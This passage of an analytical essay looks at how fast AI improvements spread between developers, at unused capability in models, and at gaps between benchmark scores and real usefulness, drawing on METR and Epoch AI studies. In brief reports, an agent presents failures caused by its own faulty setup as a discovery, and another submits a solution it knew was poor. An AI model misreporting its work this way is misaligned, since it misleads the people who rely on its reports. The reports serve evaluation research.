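| Imported: a known technique, used as it was | FlashAttention 3, a software library | 6.7 times |
| Adapted: a known technique with significant changes | A pattern of connections from image models | 3.0 times |
| Invented: a new idea from the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

The three speedups multiply to about 32 (6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6), which matches the total apart from rounding. On a logarithmic scale, a little over half the progress came from existing techniques that needed no significant changes.

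METR also graded each idea as shallow, moderate, deep or a breakthrough. Upgrading a library is shallow, while Muon counts as a breakthrough because large developers later adopted it. Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, while deep and breakthrough ideas added a further factor of only about 1.5. Most of the gain therefore came from modest ideas, which fits the market argument. However, the grades are subjective, and the record omits failed ideas.

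Only one of the first 20 records used a new invention, Muon, but about a third of the records from January 2025 onward used one. Contestants seem to have started with techniques the field already knew, and needed more ideas of their own once few of those were left.

The delay between publication and adoption varied a lot.

| Technique | Purpose | Published | First record to use it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
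| Rotary embeddings | Marks each token's position in the text | April 2021 | June 2024 | 38 months |
| Squared ReLU | Changes how artificial neurons respond to input | September 2021 | October 2024 | 37 months |
| FlashAttention 3 | Speeds up a central calculation on H100 chips | July 2024 | September 2025 | 14 months |
| FlexAttention | Helps programmers write faster versions of that calculation | August 2024 | November 2024 | 3 months |

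The two longest delays mostly reflect the contest's starting point, because contestants began with a copy of a 2019 model and had years of published work to add. According to the record list in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, a record run used rotary embeddings nine days after the first entry. Squared ReLU took between four and five months to appear in one.

FlexAttention is a clearer example because it was released after the contest had started. It made training 30% faster, and a contestant used it within about three months. FlashAttention 3 was available for more than a year before a record-setting run used it. By then the record code relied on FlexAttention, so a contestant who wanted to try FlashAttention 3 had to replace code that already worked.

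Progress was uneven even though all the code was public. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a record that stayed near three minutes from January to July 2025, then fell by another 20%, largely through improvements nobody had published elsewhere. A bug also caused the code to ignore one setting for months before an AI agent noticed it.

Muon spread in the other direction, from small models to large ones. It first appeared in a speedrun record in October 2024. Nine months later, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a far larger model trained with a version of Muon that Moonshot had modified to keep training stable over 15.5 trillion tokens. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5 at about the same time.

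Speedrun contestants can test almost any idea at full size because each run costs so little. At a 2024 rental price of $3.44 per chip per hour, a 45-minute run cost about $21, and a 1.43-minute run would cost about 66 cents. A frontier developer has to test ideas on smaller models and hope that they still work on a large one. Some speedrun tricks probably would not. Unlike the contestants, a frontier developer also can't read its competitors' code. But it has far more money, computing power and specialists than a group of volunteers, so it may find some improvements sooner.

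### Reasoning training after o1

Reasoning training spread to other developers even though its inventor kept the method secret. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek and Google both previewed their own reasoning models before the end of that year and later released fuller versions.

| Developer | Model | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1 | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
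| xAI | Grok 3 mini | 19 February 2025 | 160 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | About 200 |

Five developers had a reasoning model on the market within seven months. Anthropic and xAI released theirs only about a month after DeepSeek published its method, so at least some of the followers must have been working on the idea before then.

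R1 roughly matched o1 on tests of mathematics and science. It cost $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview. Taboga puts the computing cost of the reinforcement learning at about $294,000, roughly 5% of the $5.6 million estimated for the base model. These figures come mostly from DeepSeek and exclude earlier research and failed experiments, and later analysts questioned them. Even if the true cost was ten times higher, the first round of reasoning training was a cheap improvement for a company that already had a good base model and knew the idea worked.

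The later rounds were not cheap. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that developers including OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep scaling up reinforcement learning at the current rate for only one or two years.

### Did the full gain reach Anthropic a year late?

The ECI frontier, which combines models from several companies, became steeper in 2024. In a November 2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each developer separately. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's slope showed no similar change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled.

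nostalgebraist suggested that both breaks might be the same event, the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that it simply reached Anthropic later. If so, a method that every competitor had known about since September 2024 took more than a year to pay off fully at one of OpenAI's closest rivals. That would be a serious delay for a theory in which firms quickly collect whatever gains are available.

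Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The slopes below use only the first and last model in each period.

| Developer | Period | ECI at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1 to GPT-5 (December 2024 to August 2025) | 142.7 to 150.0 | 11.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro (August 2025 to April 2026) | 150.0 to 159.4 | 13.2 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro (March 2025 to February 2026) | 144.6 to 156.6 | 13.5 |
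| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 130.0 to 142.0 | 17.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 (February to September 2025) | 142.0 to 147.2 | 8.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Fable 5 (September 2025 to June 2026) | 147.2 to 162.5 | 22 |

Anthropic improved slowly for seven months after its first reasoning model. Google released its flagship reasoning model a month after Anthropic's and kept up with OpenAI's pace of improvement from then on. A follower could therefore improve at the faster pace without waiting a year, which suggests that any delay at Anthropic had causes specific to that company.

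Anthropic gained from reasoning before late 2025. Its score rose 12 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when non-reasoning models at the frontier were gaining about 6 a year. A straight line from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 rises by 13.4 points a year, about as fast as OpenAI and Google. On these figures, Anthropic's scores jumped early, rose slowly for a while and then grew rapidly, so where the trend seems to break depends partly on where the line starts. The scores are also uncertain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's interval runs from 139.5 to 148.5, which is wide enough to change any slope measured over seven months.

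The release of Fable 5 does not fully explain the late acceleration. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as contemporary Opus models, so some of its lead may come from being a larger model. But if the last period ends with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, the slope is 16.6 points a year, still nearly double the previous period's 8.6. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) did a similar analysis of Anthropic's own index and found that a jump with the new Mythos family, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, fit the data quite well.

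Better reasoning training is only one possible cause of that acceleration. METR attributes most of it to AI that helps with research, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). nostalgebraist found this puzzling, because OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024 came before coding agents were good enough to have caused it.

The cause of the first break, OpenAI's, is also uncertain. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the time horizon began to rise faster in February or March 2024, and that several models without reasoning are on the faster trend. The jump when reasoning models arrived could explain the early date, but not why models without reasoning are on the faster trend. If something else contributed to OpenAI's break, there is a weaker case that one method caused the breaks at both companies by reaching them in different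 years.

OpenAI also seems to have had a delay. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then gained two years of research progress at once, starting around March 2026. gw presents this as the best explanation so far, not as an established fact. If this is right, OpenAI led in reasoning while falling behind in a technique the whole industry had understood for years.

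The evidence is consistent with developers learning that a method works before they can exploit it at scale. Everybody learned of reasoning training the day o1 launched, and working versions followed within months. But running it on the largest models takes scarce computing power and fiddly engineering that teams have to learn by doing. Anthropic's slow period may have been the time it needed to learn this engineering, though public scores can't confirm that. The gap did not last, and by October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top ECI score, with Google close behind, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*.

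### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models provide another measure of how fast improvements spread, because outsiders can date both the leader's model and the one that catches up. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high on a general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 more days had passed.

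An open model can seem closer to the best proprietary model than it is when its lag is measured from the date a proprietary model first reached its score. Suppose the best proprietary score is 300 until June, when a new model raises it to 340. An open model that scores 301 in July counts as one month behind, although it is 39 points below the leader.

Other estimates use different tests. Mozilla compared time horizons, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used tests of hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), used its own aggregate measure.

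| Estimate | Open-weight models | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| General index (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo, the leading American one | December 2026 | 6 months |
| ECI (Epoch AI) | Average of the best | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Time horizon (Mozilla) | Fitted trend | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
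| Aggregate measure (CAISI) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |

Open models took longer to catch up a few years ago. On the composite score in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, they matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, 16 months after its release, and GPT-4o in December 2024, after seven months. It's less clear that the delay is still shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average delay of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

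Open models also look better on general indexes than on some specific skills. Kimi K3 ranked third on one such index at its release in July 2026, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training on a rival model's answers, as a possible reason. A model trained this way would learn little about hacking if the rival refused most hacking questions.

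Followers can stay this close with much smaller budgets because the cost of matching a known result falls quickly. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year between 2023 and 2025. At those rates, a developer that arrives four months late needs only 26% to 40% of the computing that an efficient leader used.

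These delays depend on more than how quickly ideas spread. A shortage of chips can hold back a developer that knows exactly what to do, and Raschka notes that the leaders may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Customers may also be unable to use a good model once it is released. After Kimi K3 came out, Moonshot had to temporarily stop accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing to serve them.

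## Can competing firms overlook large improvements?

Rivals can copy an improvement only after somebody has found it and shown that it works. Until then, competition won't bring it to customers, however cheap it would be. AI firms have missed large, cheap gains before. In the clearest case, players of a computer game and other early users found a way to make GPT-3 much better at arithmetic about 18 months before researchers at Google published a similar method. Firms probably miss less now in programming and mathematics, where they train their models hardest, than in work that brings them little money.

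### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020, and it got most simple multiplication problems wrong. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that large models could do far better at such problems without extra training. Their prompt included eight solved problems with the reasoning written out. This raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The previous record was 55%, set by a version of GPT-3 with extra training for the task and a second model to check its answers.

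A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) showed that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt achieved much of the gain without any examples.

Users discovered what GPT-3 could do much sooner than the nearly two years these papers suggest. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces the discovery to July 2020, when early customers and players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, got the model to solve arithmetic problems by having a fictional character talk through them. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely. Academic groups then rediscovered it several times, including in work on "scratchpads" for intermediate results, which *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) places before the Google paper.

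The trick works because a model like GPT-3 has no working memory except the text it has already written, so if it must answer at once, it has to guess. Writing out the steps also makes each one easier, and small gains per step compound. In Gwern's example, a model that gets each of five steps right 90% of the time solves the whole problem 59% of the time. At 99% per step, it solves 95%. Wei and colleagues checked that the written steps themselves caused the improvement. The model did about as badly as before when it wrote a row of dots instead, or gave its reasoning after the answer.

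In their most relevant test for this question, Kojima and colleagues tried the prompts on both the original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. The table shows accuracy on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems.

| Prompt | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3% | 17.7% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 19.0% | 78.7% |
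| Eight solved examples, answers only | 8.1% | 33.7% |
| Eight solved examples with reasoning | 44.3% | 93.0% |

The older model scored 44% with worked examples in its prompt, while the newer model scored 34% without them. So a large part of the improvement was available in 2020 just by having the model write longer answers. It was not available much earlier, since a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters instead of 175 billion scored only 6.3% with the same examples. Later training roughly doubled the score with the prompt.

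The gain was also narrow. On questions of everyday common sense, text-davinci-002 did slightly worse when it reasoned step by step.

### ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that developers had already had access to the underlying model for about ten months, and that he had expected one of them to build a chatbot with it. Demand for a chatbot had been visible even earlier. In Sequoia's *OpenAI's Sam Altman on Building the 'Core AI Subscription' for Your Life*, Altman recalled that few customers had built good businesses on GPT-3, but that people loved talking to it on OpenAI's test page even though it was "terrible at chat".

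OpenAI nearly missed the opportunity too. According to press accounts collected by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, the company shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to work on assistants for particular fields, and went back to it only when those failed to win over its own staff. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said none of the staff had thought the chatbot was really useful. When some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week, the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023), but it reached a million in five days.

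This oversight differed from the one with step-by-step prompting because GPT-3 was bad at conversation in 2020, and OpenAI first had to train models to follow instructions. After that, the remaining work was modest, and the main mistake was misjudging what people wanted. OpenAI had also long barred developers from building many of the more interesting kinds of chatbot, so it was partly responsible for the absence of a rival product.

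ChatGPT's launch raised usage much more than deployed capability, because developers could already buy a similar model. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) compares the launch to that of Netscape Navigator, which brought the web to most people in 1994 although browsers had existed since 1990. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), one reason the web then spread so fast was that millions of people already had computers and modems. To use ChatGPT, people needed only a browser.

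### Reasoning training

The third case is harder to judge. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and rivals had their own reasoning models within months. But the basic idea of training a model on its own successful reasoning was public well before then. In their 2023 review, Davidson and colleagues described a 2022 method that trained a model on its own written reasoning, improving its results on several mathematics and reasoning tests. In another method, models wrote programming puzzles and solutions, a computer checked the solutions, and the models trained on the correct ones. The extra training for this method used about 0.04% as much computing as the original training run.

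The o1 model added reinforcement learning on a much larger scale, with much longer reasoning. This may have required better models to start from, because reinforcement learning can reward only what a model sometimes gets right, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning. Release dates alone can't show whether the same training would have worked on a model from 2022 or 2023.

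DeepSeek spent little on this stage, which suggests that money was not the obstacle once a good base model existed. So part of the gain was probably available a year or more before o1. The rest depended on stronger base models and on methods that stayed stable over long training runs, and firms were working on both during that time.

### How much training was a cheap trick worth?

A rise from 8% to 44% on one test is hard to compare with a better score on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted such gains into extra training, as a ratio they call the compute-equivalent gain:

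CEG = *C′*/*C*

*C* is the computing used to train the original model. *C′* is the computing needed to train a model to match the improved system without the new technique, with both models trained as efficiently as possible. A gain of 5 means that the technique improved performance on that test as much as five times the training computing would have.

Toolformer, for example, was a small model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the original GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. Training Toolformer took about 1.5 × 10²² operations, while training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, or about 20 times as many. Because Toolformer did better than GPT-3, the true gain was larger than this ratio. Many of the other estimates are also minimums for the same reason.

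| Technique | Tested on | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | Reasoning problems | Over 9 | None | Up to 10 times higher |
| Toolformer | Facts, mathematics and dates | Over 20 | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Mathematics | Over 26 | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| LATS, an agent that explores several solutions | Programming | Over 10 | None | About 80 times higher |
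| InstructGPT, trained on human feedback | Following instructions | Over 3,900 | 0.3% | Unchanged |

If a developer triples its training compute every year, a gain equivalent to 5 times the compute equals about a year and a half of growth, and a gain equivalent to 20 times equals 2.7 years. These figures apply only to the task on which the gain was measured. Toolformer had access to a translation system and still showed no significant improvement in translation. InstructGPT's very large figure mainly reflects how inefficient it is to teach a model to follow instructions by training it on more web text, and InstructGPT's own training method brought no gain on many other language tests.

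When firms combine techniques, the total gain can be smaller or larger than the product of the separate gains. A calculator and step-by-step prompting partly fix the same mistakes, so their gains overlap. Other techniques reinforce each other. Training on carefully cleaned scientific text improved results on mathematics tests as much as using over 67 times the computing would, and this rose to over 2,000 times when the model also produced many answers and submitted the most common one.

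Davidson and colleagues relied on other researchers' published results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting on newer models, as one would expect if those models had already learned to reason this way. Gwern reports that training on such text had become standard by 2023. That training turned the overhang into part of the product, roughly three years after players of AI Dungeon found the technique.

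### Why would a firm leave a gain unused?

Researchers have little time to explore any one model. A flagship model stays current for a few months, and the base model it is built on for perhaps a year. BERT became the standard language model in 2018, and thousands of researchers spent years finding out what it could do. Few people would now spend two years on a model that a cheaper and better one will soon replace.

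Leaving a gain unused can also be the right decision. Suppose a team can spend six months adding 3 points to the current model with better prompts and tools, or adding 6 points to the next one with better training data. It should work on the next model and leave the smaller gain unused. Similarly, chipmakers had little reason to put several processor cores on a chip while single cores kept getting faster, and they did so only when that easier approach stopped working. Neglected gains can therefore make progress steadier, because firms can pursue them when their main method slows down.

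Searching for ideas that rivals can easily copy is less profitable. A firm can keep a training method secret for a while, but the prompt "Let's think step by step" is one short sentence that customers can type themselves. An AI company that spent $10 million searching for prompts like that would pay the whole cost, and its competitors would have the result within days. Customers can still search, and in 2020 they found the trick first. Thousands of people experiment with a model when a firm sells access to it, and a firm that keeps its model private loses that help.

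Finally, firms put the most effort into uses that already pay. In 2020 hardly anyone would have bought a language model to do sums, since a calculator did them perfectly. Coding agents now bring Anthropic a lot of money, so it has trained its models and built tools for that work. Running a shop brings in almost nothing, and when Anthropic let a Claude model run a small one, the company concluded that many of the model's mistakes came from a lack of scaffolding, such as more careful prompts and easier-to-use business software.

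Before a product exists, a firm can't see who would pay for it, and its own staff may be poor judges of demand. After ChatGPT's success, Sandhini Agarwal of OpenAI said in an interview that Willison quotes that people who work on these models all the time forget how surprising they can be to everybody else.

### The dispute over current models

In 2025 AI safety researchers argued online about whether current models still had a large overhang of unused capability. Those who thought so argued that people knew about only a few of GPT-3's abilities when it came out, and that better prompts and scaffolds had kept revealing more in each model since. They also said companies were racing to build the next model instead of studying the one they had. They concluded that the overhang should be large, and that most people would underestimate it because they tend to treat what they don't know about as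 if it didn't exist.

Overlooked improvements also matter for safety. If a company tests a model, judges it harmless and releases it, users may later get it to do things the testers could not. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested a safety margin, with protective measures starting before a model's measured abilities reach a dangerous level.

Sceptics asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. They had seen models misunderstand unfamiliar code and fail to solve hard bugs, which seemed to them to be failures of intelligence that no scaffold would fix. A prompt detailed enough to prevent such failures often contains much of the solution, so the person who writes it does part of the work. One sceptic proposed a better test, asking whether the best model from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match a current one with the best possible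 elicitation.

Those who believed the overhang was large replied that failing to think of examples proves little, because nobody in 2022 could have listed what people would learn to do with models over the next three years. That is fair, but it would be true whether the overhang was large or small. The original GPT-3's results partly answer the sceptic's test. With step-by-step examples, it scored higher than its successor did without them, but far lower than its successor did with them.

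The most detailed sceptical argument was that the overhang of unused capability had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. Reinforcement learning is a powerful form of elicitation because it automatically searches for ways of working that succeed. A model should therefore already be using much of its capability on tasks like those it was trained on. There could still be unused capability in messier work, where success is hard to check. If one assumes that better elicitation could at most make a model as good at messy work as it is at programming, its performance on the trained tasks gives a rough upper limit on how good it could become at messy work.

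The main exception was very heavy spending on each answer. The same sceptic guessed that users who paid as much as a human worker costs, or much more, might get results 6 to 12 months early. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year on the ECI, so this would be a gain of 7 to 14 points, more than the one-off jump when those models first arrived. But few customers would pay so much for something that will be cheap within a year, and most of this gain would cost too much to count as an overhang. Another participant objected that current reasoning may be a sensible use of money but not close to the most that money can buy. The guess also assumed the returns of existing methods, which a new method could improve.

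Another argument was that nobody can set a firm upper limit. For example, someone could claim that today's best models could automate 95% of the tasks in AI research if a strong team spent four years eliciting that ability with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Most people would call this false, but disproving it would mean doing the work, and no company will spend four years on one model. Critics replied that trends in earlier results would still give a good idea of whether the claim was plausible.

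Much of the disagreement disappears once the kind of work is specified. Both sides agreed that an agent running a simulated business might be performing below its ability. They differed most about programming, where companies have put in the most effort and where outsiders can test the question.

### Do the companies' own scaffolds find more?

METR measured most of its time horizons with two general-purpose scaffolds, and critics complained that it was therefore missing a lot of capability. If they were right, the scaffolds that AI companies build for their own coding agents should have revealed the missing capability. Nikola Jurkovic of METR tested this in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026).

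METR's ReAct is about as simple as a scaffold can be. The model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. In METR's second scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each step, several copies propose actions and several more rate them. Triframe then carries out the best-rated action. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code can also start extra copies of the model to search through code or plan. Both companies have tuned their scaffolds to their own models and written much longer instructions for them.

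Jurkovic compared the scaffolds by bootstrapping, which means recalculating the time horizons many times on random resamples of the results. If two scaffolds are equally good, each should have the longer time horizon in about half of the resamples.

| Model | METR's scaffold | Company's scaffold | Resamples in which the company's scaffold won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
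| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

Claude Code and ReAct performed about the same. Codex did somewhat worse than Triframe, though the difference was not statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result, although it had seemed at first to need more.

Some of the failures came from running interactive products with no user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a task by offering to do more. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. Both might have done better with someone checking their work, as customers usually do. Jurkovic also thought that a version of GPT-5 trained specifically for Codex might perform better in it, but doubted that it would even double the time horizon. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled about every four months, so even a doubling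 would be an overhang of only about four months.

The result is good evidence that commercial scaffolds offered no large gain over METR's on these tasks. It doesn't conflict with the large gain that Davidson and colleagues reported for an agent scaffold, because they compared an agent with a model that had no scaffold, whereas by 2026 even METR's plainest scaffold let the model act, look at the result and try again. The comparison can't reveal improvements that METR and both companies all missed, and it covers mostly software work, where a large overhang was least likely.

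### From a missed method to a jump in the trend

Suppose capability rises by 12 points each year, with 2 points from small fixes and 10 from one important new method. Every firm overlooks the second year's method. A researcher finds it in the third year, and because it is cheap and works on existing models, firms ship it along with the third year's method.

| Year | Score if nobody misses anything | Score with one late method | Gain that year |
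|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 112 | 112 | 12 |
| 2 | 124 | 114 | 2 |
| 3 | 136 | 136 | 22 |
| 4 | 148 | 148 | 12 |

The average over four years is still 12 points a year, but customers get almost nothing in the second year and nearly twice the usual gain in the third. The jump is larger the longer firms overlook the method. It can also grow with each stronger model that firms train in the meantime, because some methods help better models more. Compared with examples that gave only answers, worked examples with reasoning raised the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 by about 2 points and that of the largest GPT-3 by 36.

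The frontier stops advancing only if all the leading firms miss the same improvement. If three firms each have a 30% chance of missing a method in a given year, and their chances are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7%. One firm can therefore fall behind while the frontier keeps advancing, as OpenAI may have done in pretraining. But the firms hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and compete for the same customers. If they tend to miss the same methods, the chance that all three miss one rises towards 30%.

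When firms adopt an overlooked method late, the capability score returns to its earlier trend line and then rises at the old pace. After reasoning models arrived, the ECI jumped and then kept rising faster than before. An overlooked improvement might explain the jump, but it can explain the sustained faster pace only if the method keeps producing gains as firms scale it up.

The flat stretch is harder to interpret while it is happening. A forecaster in the second year of the example sees 2 points of progress and can't tell whether the field is running out of improvements or has overlooked one. The next year will also be slow if improvements are running out, but it could be the fastest on record if everyone has missed one.

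## Do firms improve what is useful or what is easy to measure?

Competition rewards useful improvements only if customers can tell which models are more useful. When they can't, they judge by what they can see, such as published test scores, the first few answers, or how pleasant the model is to talk to. Firms then have a reason to improve those things instead. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found large gaps between how good AI systems looked and how much they helped, even when the users were experts. Customers who use a model heavily and check its results can punish a firm within weeks for putting appearance ahead of usefulness, but in many kinds of work nobody checks the results.

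Usefulness can rise steadily with scores even if the scores overstate it. If models were always half as useful as their scores implied, a straight-line rise in scores would still mean a straight-line rise in usefulness, only less steep. The trend in scores becomes misleading if usefulness falls further behind in proportion to the scores, or suddenly catches up.

### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An agent writes a change to the code, and automated tests check whether it works. In the projects themselves, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to accept it. METR (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects and had them review 296 changes written by five AI models. Most of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person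 or a model had written a change.

Maintainers were also strict with human-written code. When METR showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automated tests. Some of the rejected code was only untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or didn't fix the original problem.

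The evidence that the gap was widening is much weaker. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a difference. The tests clearly overstated how good the code was, but they may have been roughly accurate about how fast it was improving.

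The agents also had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments. METR thought better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old. Its main advance over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, which the tests don't measure, so Anthropic was improving at least one thing that didn't count toward any benchmark score. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse.

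Tests can also reject code that works. OpenAI points out that a project's tests are often too strict for this purpose, because a programmer wrote them to check one particular solution. METR found little of this in its sample. For 27 problems, its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests, and they would have accepted a change for only one of those problems.

### Can users tell whether AI saves them time?

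In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested whether experienced programmers are good judges of a tool they use every day. The study included 16 developers and 246 tasks, which took two hours on average and came from large projects the developers had worked on for about five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

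The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Experts in economics and machine learning were even less accurate, predicting reductions of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers knew their code very well and worked to high standards, which left little room for AI to help. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most of them reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues warned that the slowdown may not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code. Some developers also said that AI made the work less effortful, which is a reasonable thing to pay for. But the developers wrongly believed that AI was saving them time, and that kind of mistake weakens the incentive to make the tools faster to work with. If customers already think a tool saves them a fifth of their time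 when it actually slows them down, a company that makes it save time gets little extra credit.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | February to June 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers | From August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
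| 47 new developers | From August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates point to a speed-up, though neither interval excludes zero. METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers who expected the most from AI increasingly refused to take part in a study that made them do half their work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this worse. Others ran several agents at once while doing something else, so they couldn't say how long each task had taken.

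Most of these problems hide the cases where AI helps most, so the true speed-up is probably larger than the table shows. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that newer models make developers materially faster. Developers may also be better at judging where AI helps than the first trial implied. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The difference is weak evidence that they knew which tasks AI would speed up, even if they were wrong about how much.

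### Epoch AI's own work

Another way to test whether a model is useful is to give it tasks from someone's job. Epoch AI first tried this in February 2026, when one of its researchers gave agents a set of his regular tasks and they failed every one. In October it tried again with six models and 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart write that each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, then had one attempt without help.

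The best two models in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI would set for its staff. The paper explains that this doesn't mean the job is 65% automated, because the models may have met the easy requirements and Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported those failures as an important discovery about the models, which a reader who didn't check the setup could easily have believed.

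In November Epoch AI tested another six models, including the two that led its capabilities index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard for an employee on any task. The two leaders were roughly level on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the requirements, 17 percentage points fewer than Claude Fable 5.2. An employer who chose between them by index score would have missed this large difference. The tasks are few and come from one small research organisation, so another employer might find a different gap, or find that GPT-6.2 Astra does better.

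Work like this can also make steady improvement look sudden to the customer. A model that goes from meeting 65% of the requirements to meeting 95% still needs a person to find and fix its mistakes. Once it meets every requirement, the employer can hand over the task. Epoch AI had already dropped one simple charting task from the October test, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try and the staff had begun to automate it.

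### Choosing the best of 27 scores

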